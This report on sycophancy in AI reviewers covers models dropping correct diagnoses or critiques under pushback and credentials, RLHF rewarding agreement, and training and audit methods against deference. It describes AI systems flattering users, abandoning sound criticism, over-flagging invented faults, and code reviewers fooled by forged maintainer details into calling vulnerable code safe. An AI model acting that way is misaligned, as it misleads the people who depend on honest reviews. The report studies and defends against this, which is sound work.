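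GPT-4o was less likely to abandon a correct diagnosis when the user repeatedly claimed a medical title. When a user disagreed ten times in the same words, the model changed a correct diagnosis at least once in 22.7% of cases, compared with 9.7% when the user claimed to be a physician and 8.3% when they claimed to be a senior one. The number of physicians who disagreed had a larger effect. Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned 2.8% of its correct diagnoses when one physician disagreed without proposing an alternative, but 39.8% when three did. It abandoned none if the message added that the current clinical guideline supported its original diagnosis, although it couldn't check this.

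### Rebuttals that offer sources or reasons

Earlier research had raised concerns about rebuttals that sound scholarly. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues disputed answers that ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had given to mathematical and medical questions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which reuses this test, describes four kinds of rebuttal: simple disagreement, an appeal to authority, a justification and a citation. All four contradict the model's first answer, whether or not it was right.

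In tests by Fanous and colleagues, models changed their answers after a rebuttal in 58.2% of cases. They moved to a right answer in 43.5% of all cases and to a wrong one in 14.7%. The researchers call both sycophancy, but a reviewer should drop a mistaken criticism. Rebuttals with citations caused the most changes to wrong answers, while simple rebuttals produced the most corrections.

In newer models, however, Ping and colleagues found that citing an invented source made users less persuasive once the model had answered correctly. Users then got the model to accept a false claim 8.7% of the time with no source, 6.6% with an invented article and 5.7% with invented guidelines. Qwen2.5-72B was an exception, giving way 12.6% of the time to an invented article and 7.9% to no source. When the false claim came with the original question, invented sources made the models more likely to accept it.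 This may be because the models spent more of their written reasoning examining the evidence if they had already answered.

A confident assertion can be as persuasive to a model as evidence. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, challenged eight models' answers with conflicting answers from other models. When the first answer was right, the models abandoned it 45.2% of the time on average after a rebuttal containing the other model's full reasoning, and 75.7% of the time after the bare sentence "The answer should be C", with the letter changed to fit. A model might read that sentence as an instruction, so confidence alone may not explain its effect.

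The same study tested a possible remedy, which was to show the model both answers side by side and ask which was better, instead of presenting the rebuttal as a user's reply. The share of right answers that the model abandoned fell from 23.5% to 13.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 80.3% to 43.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, but GPT-4o mini did worse. Zhu and colleagues made a similar comparison with GPT-4o and found no significant difference. For some models, then, it may help to have a fresh copy judge a criticism and its rebuttal together, without being told which side is the user's.

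### Author rebuttals to AI reviewers

Scientific conferences let authors formally dispute their reviews, so human reviewers' responses provide a standard for comparing models with people. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) reports that reviewers were more likely to raise their scores after rebuttals that clarified a point with evidence than after vague or generic defences. Other reviewers' scores also strongly predicted score changes, so reviewers weren't responding to evidence alone.

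AI reviewers seem less discriminating. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on papers submitted to ICLR 2025 and found that the reviewers gave in to confident rebuttals that contained no evidence.

*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) tested rebuttals that tried to answer the criticisms. The researchers used the open model gpt-oss-120b to review 1,963 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. Another copy of the model played the author, responding to the most severe criticisms and sometimes promising revisions. The AI reviewers then gave a final recommendation, which the researchers compared with the conference's real decision.

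The rebuttals made the recommendations less accurate. For a reviewer told to concentrate on experiments, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 64.8 to 59.7. The reported share of papers it wrongly accepted rose from 43.8% to 75.7%, and the share it wrongly rejected fell from 86.3% to 47.8%. These error rates can't be taken at face value, because a reviewer with the pre-rebuttal rates would do worse than a coin toss, yet the paper elsewhere reports 67.6% accuracy for this reviewer. But the changes went in the same direction for all three types of reviewer for which the researchers report this comparison. Sahu and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible cause. The reviewers may also have given the authors credit for revisions they had only promised.

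Even real revisions may earn more credit than they deserve. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers gave papers higher scores after a language model had revised them in response to the reviews. The researchers checked 22 of these papers by hand and found that the revisions had addressed 81 (47%) of the 174 criticisms that a change to the text could have resolved. A higher score therefore doesn't show that the criticisms were resolved. It would be safer to have the reviewer check each of its original criticisms and say which ones the author has answered.

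### One disputed step in a proof

In a made-up example, a professor submits a proof about pairs of whole numbers, a and b, whose sum is odd. Step 4 divides both sides of an equation by a − b. The AI reviewer writes: "The proof never shows that a and b are different. If they can be equal, Step 4 divides by zero and the main theorem is unproved. I think there is a 70% chance this is a real error."

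The professor might reply: "The sum of a and b is odd. If they were equal, their sum would be 2a, which is even." This new argument answers the criticism, and the reviewer can check it quickly. The reviewer should withdraw the claim of a fatal flaw and report a minor gap in the explanation instead: "You are right. Two equal whole numbers have an even sum, so a and b must differ and Step 4 is valid. I suggest adding that sentence to the proof."

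Suppose the professor writes instead, "I have worked in this field for thirty years, and this step is entirely standard." The reviewer might answer, "Thank you for clarifying. Given your experience, I withdraw my comment." This withdrawal is unjustified because the professor has said nothing about a and b. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) classes this as a form of sycophancy, in which a model reverses a well-reasoned position under pressure without new information or argument. Step 4 happens to be valid, but the reviewer doesn't know why, and it would have withdrawn the comment just as readily if the step had been wrong. Replying "You are in a better position to judge this than I am" would be no better, because it avoids the question.

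The professor's experience makes it somewhat more likely that the reviewer has missed something, as the Bayesian argument for deference implies, and that is a good reason to reread the proof. If the reviewer still can't find the answer, it could write: "I have checked the proof again and lowered my estimate to 50%, but I still can't see why a and b must be different. I would withdraw the criticism if you could show that they must be, or if the proof dealt separately with the case where they are equal. An equal pair that meets the theorem's conditions would confirm the error." The professor then knows what is missing and can supply the argument about odd sums in one line.

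Judging by the clinical experiments, a model would find a plausible but inadequate argument harder to resist than the professor's rank. The professor might write, "In all forty examples in Section 5, a and b are different." This is relevant and true, and a model could easily mistake it for an answer to the criticism. The reviewer should keep the criticism and explain that the theorem covers infinitely many pairs, so forty examples can't show that a and b are never equal.

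## How to train candid and calibrated criticism

A model may learn in training to withdraw a sound criticism when a professor mentions thirty years of experience. Developers often train models on human approval, which rewards softer criticism if people prefer agreeable feedback. Developers can also train for candour directly, but the methods have side effects, and some make a model less willing to accept good corrections.

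### How approval can reward softness

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's replies to the same request. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which replies they prefer, and developers then train the first model to write replies that score well. Suppose raters compare one report saying that Step 3 of a proof fails with another calling the proof elegant. If they can't follow the proof, they may choose the flattering report, and the reward model will learn to favour similar reports.

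Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found signs of sycophancy in five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They asked each assistant to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, then repeated the request with a sentence saying that the user had written the text, liked it or disliked it. The assistants were more positive when users said they had written or liked the text, and more negative when users said they disliked it. The test did not vary the user's expertise.

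The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 comparisons from one of Anthropic's datasets of human preferences. Other things being equal, raters tended to choose replies that matched the user's views, but they also favoured truthful replies. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement of a user's misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the error, it usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because the researchers had selected each endorsement from 4,096 attempts. Biased feedback increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but it was already present at the start, so earlier training probably contributed.

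OpenAI had a similar problem with a GPT-4o update that it released in April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it.

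Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can amplify a preference for agreement. In their idealised version of RLHF, training changes the probability of each reply as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

β measures how strongly training pursues the reward. In a made-up example, a model softens 20% of its reviews, and softened reviews earn one more unit of reward than frank ones. At a β of 1, training raises the share of softened reviews to 40%, and at a β of 2 it raises it to 65%. If the model had softened only 0.1% of its reviews to begin with, a β of 2 would raise the share to just 0.7%.

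For each of many questions, the researchers generated 64 replies that endorsed a user's wrong answer and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers repeatedly picked the highest-scoring reply, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false claim. In the made-up example, a penalty of one unit for softening would return the share of softened reviews to 20%. The researchers haven't tested their own penalty, and it needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which can be subtle.

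They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who made the request rates the replies. If so, developers should be wary of training AI reviewers on authors' ratings of the reviews they receive.

Newer evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is modest. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, an October 2026 study from Meta, examined three datasets of human preferences. The table shows how much more often raters chose the more agreeable of two replies than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

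| Dataset | All claims | Valid claims about the user's own actions or work | Unverifiable claims about the user's own actions or work |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +15.1 | +8.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +11.5 | +7.9 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +3.1 | −1.5 |

Much of the preference for agreement therefore concerns cases where agreement is appropriate. A model could still wrongly learn from these cases that agreement itself earns reward. The preference also seems to depend on who rates the replies and what they are asked to judge. Community Alignment, which showed almost no preference for agreement, recruited people from five countries to capture diverse values.

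Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The Meta researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with judges whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

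### Training critics on planted flaws

One remedy is to have raters judge critiques of work that contains a flaw they already know about. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used this approach to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticises code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and explained each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They tried to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code for thoroughness, accuracy and overall quality. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to score well on the reward model.

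A confident critique that misses the bug is less likely to impress a rater who knows where the bug is. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, perhaps because raters agreed less about which critiques were good.

Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. On planted bugs, training the model to write critiques helped about as much as 30 times more computing power in its initial training would have, by a rough extrapolation. But CriticGPT still invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did.

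Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but also contained more false alarms. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques, added a bonus to each one's reward score for every passage it criticised, and chose the critique with the highest total. Suppose one critique has a reward score of 1.5 and criticises two passages, while another has a score of 0.7 and criticises six. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the first has the higher total, 1.7 to 1.3. With a bonus of 0.3, the second does, 2.5 to 2.1. A developer can therefore get longer or shorter critiques by changing the bonus, without retraining the model, but someone still has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

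In 2026, Alharbi and Biswas and colleagues used planted flaws to test reviewers of scientific papers, and developers could use similar flaws for training. AI reviewers can also catch more errors without better training, as Google's PAT did by changing how its model worked through each paper.

CriticGPT learned from code written by ChatGPT, so its training didn't address deference to senior people. To train against that deference, developers could randomly label both flawed and sound code as written by a senior or junior programmer. The labels would then carry no information about bugs, so a model that relied on them would lose reward.

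### Teaching the same assessment for every author

Telling a model to ignore prestige may not stop prestige from influencing it. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) reports that, across eight models, 39.2% of recommendations changed when only signs of authority, such as a paper's venue, changed. Mild instructions to disregard authority backfired in leading commercial models. Instructions also reduced how much models talked about authority more than they reduced its influence, so a reviewer might no longer mention that a paper came from Harvard but still favour it for that reason.

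Consistency training tries to stop information about the author from influencing a model's review. A developer could ask a model to review a function with no author named and save the review. The developer would then add to the request that the principal security engineer wrote the function, and train the model to respond with the saved review. Repeating this with many functions and author descriptions should teach the model to ignore the descriptions.

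In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer multiple-choice questions as if the user hadn't suggested a wrong answer. They also tried a version that matches the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of its words. Both versions reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, and matching the words didn't harm general knowledge. Using saved answers from an older, weaker model generally worked less well, so developers should generate new answers for each model they train.

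Consistency training can also make a model ignore useful information. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions of the training on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. One version, introduced in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), rewards a model for choosing the suggested answer about as often with the suggestion as without it. All four made the models less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but they reduced the influence of correct suggestions by about as much.

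A reviewer model loses little by learning to ignore an author's job title, because being a professor is weak evidence about whether Step 4 divides by zero. But if this training also covered the author's replies, the model might learn to ignore relevant arguments, such as the explanation that two equal numbers have an even sum. Developers should therefore vary only the author's standing and keep any relevant argument the same.

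The effect also depended on where the suggestion appeared. All four methods removed 80–100% of the influence of wrong suggestions when the suggestion came first, as in training. The two methods that match the model's internal processing removed only 14–28% when it came after the answer options. A reviewer trained with job titles at the start of the request might therefore still defer when an author mentions a job title in a later reply. The training also had less effect on new kinds of cue, such as misleading examples. Gupta and colleagues cite another experiment in which consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

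Consistent reviews can also be wrong. If the model misses the overflow when no author is named, training on that review teaches it to miss the overflow no matter who the author is. Developers need to check the saved reviews before training on them, and one way is to plant flaws in the work being reviewed.

Another method allows some differences between replies. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) adjusts reinforcement learning rewards so that they are equal on average for two requests that differ only in demographic details. The researchers labelled about 2,500 pairs of requests by whether those details should affect a correct reply. The method made replies more consistent while preserving their quality. A similar approach could let an AI reviewer explain an overflow more fully to a beginner while requiring it to report the same flaw to an expert.

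### Rewarding honest confidence

Consistent reviews can still be overconfident or timid. A scoring rule addresses this by comparing the model's stated confidence in a flaw with whether the flaw is real. A common choice is squared error. For a stated confidence of q, the error is (1 − q)² if the flaw is real and q² if it isn't, and training rewards a low error.

The table gives the expected error when a suspected flaw has an 80% chance of being real.

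| Stated confidence | Error if the flaw is real | Error if it isn't | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

A model scored on the squared error of its stated probabilities has the lowest expected error when it reports what it believes. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that a flaw it found in a professor's paper is real. If it says 80%, its expected error is 0.16. If it says 50% to seem modest, its expected error is 0.25, and if it exaggerates to 100%, its expected error is 0.20. In general, if the true probability is p and the model states q, the expected error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p.

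If a rule scores only reported flaws, reporting a flaw with an honest 80% confidence brings an average penalty of 0.16, while leaving it out brings none. The model therefore scores best by writing an empty review or mentioning only flaws it is certain about.

Planted flaws can close this gap, because the trainer knows about them even if the model doesn't report them. If the model reports no flaw in a passage, the trainer can score that as a stated confidence of zero. Leaving out the flaw the model is 80% confident about then has an expected error of 0.80, and reporting it at that confidence lowers the expected error by 0.64.

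The model now has the opposite problem: it should report almost everything, because an honest report gains p², where p is the probability that the flaw is real, and this is positive even when p is 1%. A small fixed penalty for each comment corrects this. A penalty of 0.0023 makes comments worthwhile above a probability of about 4.8%, which was the threshold when a false alarm wasted one hour and a missed flaw wasted 20. If a false alarm instead wastes eight hours, the penalty should be about 0.082, which raises the threshold to 28.6%.

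The trainer should give more weight to errors in the model's stated probabilities when the suspected flaw would be more serious. Otherwise, a model can be rewarded as much for finding a misprint it is sure of as for finding a security hole it is sure of. The extra weight should apply whether or not the flaw turns out to be real. If errors counted five times as much only when a serious flaw was real, a model that believed a flaw had a 20% chance of being real would get its best expected score by claiming 56%.

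Calibration also depends on the share of flawed passages in training. In the earlier example, a flag multiplied the odds of a flaw by six. If half of the training passages contain planted flaws, a flag is right 86% of the time, and the model will learn to report that probability. If only 4% of an expert's passages are flawed, the same flag is right 20% of the time, so a model that was well calibrated in training would be badly overconfident when reviewing that expert's work. Developers can reduce this error by matching the training mix to real work or by correcting the stated probabilities afterwards.

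Trainers don't know about every flaw in the work the model reviews. If the model finds a real bug that nobody planted, automatic scoring will count it as a false alarm and train the model to give correct criticism less confidence. People or tests need to check at least some of the reports that don't match a planted flaw.

### Changing activations linked to deference

Developers can also alter a model's activations as it runs, without retraining it. Mammen and colleagues collected correct answers written in the style of an expert and of a novice, without mentioning anyone's rank. They recorded the models' activations for both styles and calculated the average difference. They then subtracted this difference while the models answered medical questions for which a physician had endorsed a wrong answer. The models deferred less to the physician, and their accuracy moved back towards its level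 without an endorsement.

This also gives some evidence that models treat polished style as a sign of expertise. The researchers derived the adjustment from writing style alone, yet it changed how models responded to a job title. But the expert answers were also more technical, so fluency may not have caused the change.

The main side effect is again that the model gives less weight to useful corrections. Shapira and colleagues, who found this trade-off with written instructions in their work on in-context updating, also adjusted activations in two small open models. Across the methods they tried on these models, the more a method reduced agreement with users, the more it tended to reduce agreement with reliable sources.

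Another difficulty is that softness has several components. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) found that agreement with false claims and praise for the user correspond to different patterns of activation, and that strengthening one had little effect on the other. Training a model to stop saying "brilliant question" could therefore leave it just as likely to agree that 18 − 12 is 5.

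Vennemeyer and colleagues could also change how often the model agreed with false claims without much affecting its agreement with true ones, which seems to conflict with the trade-off that Shapira and colleagues report. But they analysed questions that the model could already answer correctly. An author's rebuttal often requires the model to learn from a correction, which is harder than agreeing with a user who repeats an answer it already knows.

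A more graded approach may suit reviews better, since softening is a matter of degree. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, had a model rewrite neutral replies in three increasingly sycophantic steps and three steps in the opposite direction. They kept only the internal features that strengthened steadily across these steps, then suppressed or reversed those linked to sycophancy. This reduced sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B more than the alternatives they tested, including written instructions. Their questions were built around descriptions of users, so it isn't clear whether the method would make a reviewer report more real flaws.

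### Whether candour carries over to new settings

Developers can't train a reviewer on every kind of expert and every kind of work, but training on code seems to have made CriticGPT useful on other work too. OpenAI applied it to ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which wasn't code. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Without critiques, second raters reached a similar conclusion about 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised.

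*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) describes how Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in one test, a set of fictional dilemmas, fell almost to zero, although the training looked very different from the test. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

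A developer might train a reviewer on pairs of reviews in which the expert's job title differs, and also train it to advise a nervous junior colleague on how to tell a famous professor about a fatal error. The advice training might teach the reviewer the reasons for candour and not just a response to the word "professor". This is a guess by analogy with the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, which didn't involve reviewing.

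In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only narrow contexts. Consistency training fits this description, since it has a weaker effect on new cues. A developer who trains a model on code reviews that mention job titles should therefore test it on papers with famous names, and on authors who mention their experience only after receiving criticism.

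### Harshness towards experts and invented faults

Training against deference can also go too far. Suppose a reviewer flags 50 of 100 flawed functions and 20 of 100 sound ones when a senior engineer is named as the author. If training penalises only missed flaws, the reviewer might learn to flag 80 flawed functions and 50 sound ones. It would look much less deferential but would be no better at telling sound code from flawed. GPT 5.2 already leaned towards harshness with the security engineer in one test by Shahriar and colleagues.

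A critic may also learn that all work has flaws to find. Most of CriticGPT's training examples contained a planted bug. A reviewer that rarely sees sound work in training has little reason to learn that "I found no serious problems" can be the right answer. The training set should therefore include sound work by both experts and novices, and training should penalize invented faults equally whether the work carries a famous name or an unknown one.

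Training for disputes needs the same balance, because a model rewarded only for keeping its criticisms will learn to reject valid rebuttals. Developers could pair each criticism with two replies from the same professor, one that cites only experience and one that shows why the criticism is wrong. They would reward the model for keeping the criticism after the first reply and withdrawing it after the second. They could also attribute both replies to a student, to check that the model withdrew the criticism because of the argument and not the professor's title.

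## How to audit a reviewer for deference to experts

A developer can check whether such training has worked by running a matched-pair audit. The developer gives the reviewer the same flawed work several times, changes only what it is told about the author, and compares the flaws it reports. A journal or company can do the same with a reviewer it has bought. The main difficulty is distinguishing deference from the model's ordinary randomness.

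### Preparing the works

The works should be unpublished, because a published paper and its authors' names may be in a model's training data. Alharbi used conference papers submitted after the two models' training data ended. However, the public version of an accepted paper was the final one, which the authors could have corrected after review. Alharbi used the Internet Archive to recover the version that human reviewers had seen, but could do so for only 16 accepted papers. An auditor comparing AI reviews with human ones needs to check that both are about the same text.

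The auditor then plants flaws but leaves in the work the evidence that exposes each one. In one of Alharbi's examples, the abstract claims a 2.5× speed-up while the results still report 2.25×. The auditor also keeps a sound copy of each work and counts a false alarm if the reviewer criticises the same passage there. The reviewer's other criticisms may concern real flaws that nobody planted, so experts should check a sample of them without knowing which author the reviewer saw.

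Each copy, flawed or sound, needs a version with no author, one with a junior author and one with a senior author. The version with no author shows whether a gap between reviews of the other two comes from trust in the senior author or suspicion of the junior one. The author descriptions should differ only in standing and give no hint about the quality of the work. Several pairs of descriptions are worth trying, because GPT 5.2 favoured different authors under the two pairs that Shahriar and colleagues used.

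Every review should start in a new session, so that nothing carries over from the last one. Howell and colleagues did this and recorded the exact release of GPT-4o mini they tested. An audit covers only the release tested, so the developer should repeat it after an update.

### What to score

| Outcome | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Flaw mentioned | Whether the review raises the planted flaw at all |
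| Location correct | Whether it points to the right line, passage or table |
| Severity | How far its rating is from one that experts agreed in advance |
| Stated confidence | The probability it gives, or its choice of high, medium or low |
| Hedging | How many words such as "might" and "perhaps" it uses when stating the flaw |
| Place in the review | Where the flaw comes among the criticisms, such as second of nine |
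| Overall score | The rating or recommendation |

A reviewer could mention a flaw to both authors but list it second of nine comments for the junior author and eighth for the senior one. A count of detected flaws would not show this difference.

Scoring seven outcomes also raises the chance of a false positive. If the outcomes were independent and the author made no difference, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one reached the usual 5% significance level. The auditor should therefore choose a main outcome beforehand. A good choice is whether the review identifies the right flaw in the right place, because a model can call code unsafe for the wrong reason.

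### Changes in both directions

Suppose an auditor plants one flaw in each of 400 works. The reviewer reports 40 flaws only when the author is junior and 20 only when the author is senior. It reports each of the other 340 for both authors or for neither. The net gap is 20 flaws out of 400, or 5 percentage points, but the outcome differs for 60 flaws, or 15%.

McNemar's test, which Shahriar and colleagues also used, uses only the 60 flaws that changed. If the author's standing made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 60 tosses splitting 40 to 20 or more unevenly is about 0.01, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

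The table shows why an audit should report both the net gap and the total number of changes.

| Reported only for junior | Reported only for senior | Net gap | Total changes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5 points | 5% | Below 0.001 |
| 40 | 20 | 5 points | 15% | 0.01 |
| 120 | 100 | 5 points | 55% | 0.20 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 points | 15% | 1.00 |

The same net gap can be strong or weak evidence of deference, depending on how many outcomes changed. The last row has no net gap, but the reviewer may still be treating authors differently in ways that cancel out, as may have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the code experiment. Christian and Mazor argue in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) that a bias in one person's favour doesn't offset a bias against someone else. If a reviewer hides an overflow from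 a senior engineer, the overflow stays in the engineer's code even if the reviewer is also too lenient with a graduate elsewhere.

The total number of changed answers can also mislead, because models often change their answers even when the request stays the same. Zhao and colleagues asked models twice which of two programs was better. Qwen3-4B made the same choice 84% of the time and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B only 59%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A model can also be consistent but inaccurate. When a note said that the first program's author communicated confidently, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B made the same choice 86% of the time, but it chose correctly in only 8% of cases where the second program was better.

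The auditor therefore needs to run each version again without changing anything. Suppose these reruns change the outcome for 48 of the 400 flaws on average, compared with 60 when the author changes. The extra 12 changes reveal something about how standing acts. If pⱼ is the chance that the reviewer reports a particular flaw for the junior author, and pₛ is the chance for the senior author, then on average:

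share changed between authors − share changed on reruns = average of (pⱼ − pₛ)²

Here the left side is 15% − 12% = 3%. The square root of 3% is about 17%, so the author's standing typically changes a flaw's chance of being reported by about 17 points, far more than the net gap of 5. If standing lowered every flaw's chance by the same 5 points, it would add only one change in 400. So standing must affect some flaws much more than others, or raise some flaws' chances and lower others'. But the counts of 60 and 48 are noisy, so the auditor would need several reruns to be confident of this.

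McNemar's test also assumes that the flaws are independent. A reviewer that skims a paper with five planted flaws may miss all five for the same reason. The simplest solution is to plant one flaw per paper. Otherwise, the analysis should group flaws by paper.

The auditor should make the same comparison for false alarms on the sound copies, to check whether only the reporting threshold has moved.

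### Testing for equal treatment

Suppose another reviewer reports 22 flaws only for the junior author and 18 only for the senior one. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.64. This non-significant result could mean that the reviewer treats both authors alike or that the audit was too small to detect a difference. Alharbi concluded from p-values of 0.19 and 0.49 that author identity had no influence, without testing whether the effect was small enough to ignore.

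Equivalence testing can show that the gap is acceptably small. Before the audit, the auditor chooses the largest acceptable gap, such as 3 points in either direction. The reviewer passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval, a range of gaps that fit the data, lies within that margin.

| Planted flaws | Only junior | Only senior | Net gap | 90% interval | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 20 | 5 points | 1.8 to 8.2 | No |
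| 400 | 22 | 18 | 1 point | −1.6 to 3.6 | No |
| 1,600 | 88 | 72 | 1 point | −0.3 to 2.3 | Yes |

The audit in the middle row shows neither a difference nor equal treatment, and only more data can resolve this. More erratic reviewers need more data. A perfectly fair reviewer that changes 15% of its outcomes at random needs about 1,400 planted flaws for an 80% chance of passing, compared with about 480 if it changes 5%. Averaging several runs of each version can reduce these numbers.

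The acceptable margin should depend on the harm a missed flaw could do. A journal might tolerate a reviewer missing 3 more misprints in every 100 for senior authors, but a company probably shouldn't tolerate the same increase in missed security holes. A reviewer can also pass because changes in opposite directions cancel out, so the auditor still has to compare the total changes with those on reruns.

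### Flaws, scores and judges that can mislead

An audit can't detect much deference if the flaws it uses are too hard to find, as in Alharbi's experiment, where the models missed most of them. Very easy flaws cause a similar problem, because the reviewer reports them whoever the author is. The auditor can run a pilot with no author named and choose flaws that the reviewer finds in, say, 30–70% of runs. The main audit should then use fresh runs, since some flaws will have landed in that range by luck.

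Before comparing scores across authors, the auditor should also check that the reviewer scores the flawed copies below the sound ones. Howell and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 125,000 paper-review pairs in which fully AI-written reviews gave ratings too close together to separate good papers from bad. If a reviewer scores this way, equal scores for different authors are weak evidence of fairness.

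Large audits usually need another model to judge whether each review found the planted flaw. If this judge can see the author's name, it may introduce the bias the audit is meant to measure. Suppose the reviewer correctly reports 200 of the 400 flaws for each author, but the judge accepts 95% of the reports about the junior author's work and 85% of those about the senior author's. The judge would credit 190 and 170 flaws, creating a 5-point gap in the measured detection rates even though the reviewer treated both authors equally.

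The judge should receive only the review and a description of the planted flaw. The auditor also has to remove remarks such as "given the author's distinguished record" from the review, but leave in any hedging about the flaw. To test the judge, the auditor can show it the same review twice with different author names and see whether its verdict changes.

Even an impartial judge adds noise. In Alharbi's experiment, a person rechecked 63 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 58, or 92%. A judge that was wrong at random 8% of the time would make about 59 of 400 outcomes appear to change between two identical sets of reviews. That is almost as many as the 60 changes in the example, so reruns should repeat the judging as well as the reviewing.

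Alharbi's experiment also used one model, Pixtral-Large, to propose the errors, review the papers and judge the reviews. A model may be unusually good or bad at recognising the kinds of error it proposes. Using separate models avoids this problem.

### Blinding the reviewer

If an audit finds deference, the obvious safeguard is to hide the author's identity. Ordinary software can remove much of the identifying information from a document before it reaches the model. Alharbi removed author names, acknowledgements and reference lists, and cropped page headers. In real reviewing, though, a reviewer without the reference list can't check whether a paper cites earlier work correctly.

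A model may still recognise the work. GPT-4o mini correctly identified who wrote 6 of the 10 papers that Howell and colleagues planned to use, although it had no internet access and the journal published the papers after the model's training data ended. That data included earlier drafts and press coverage, which gave the titles and authors. The researchers altered the titles and abstracts, then checked that the model could no longer name the authors.

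Howell and colleagues report that human reviewers also often recognise senior authors despite blinding. Blinding may therefore fail most often for the people most likely to benefit from deference. Before relying on it, a journal can test whether the model can guess who wrote the paper. The journal can also block the model from searching the web during the review. A failed guess is reassuring but not conclusive, because a familiar style or topic might still suggest an eminent author.

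Telling a model to ignore identity is easier, but it works less well. Christian and Mazor gave 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, to GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B. Some versions stated the person's race and gender, and others left them out. They measured in log-odds how far the model's answer moved from its blinded answer. A shift of 1 multiplies or divides the odds of a "yes" by about 2.7.

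| Instruction to GPT-4.1 | Average distance from its blinded answer |
|---|---|
| None | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 9.24 |

The instructions partly reduced the average advantage of some groups, but they moved individual decisions further from the blinded decisions. In one scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favoured men when given no instruction and women when told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender. The best method was to give the model the answer of a fresh copy that had not seen the person's race or gender.

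Shahriar and colleagues found that the effect of instructions varied widely between AI code reviewers. They added forged details to vulnerable code, including a well-known maintainer's email address, a list of passed security checks and a note that false alarms cause delays. With these details, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the code safe in 45% of the cases where it had previously caught the vulnerability. A detailed warning that such information might be misleading cut this to 6%. The same warning lowered Llama 4 Maverick's rate only from 93% to 88%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 16% to 25%. These rates don't measure deference to experts alone, because the forged details covered more than the author's identity and some verdicts would probably have changed on an identical rerun.

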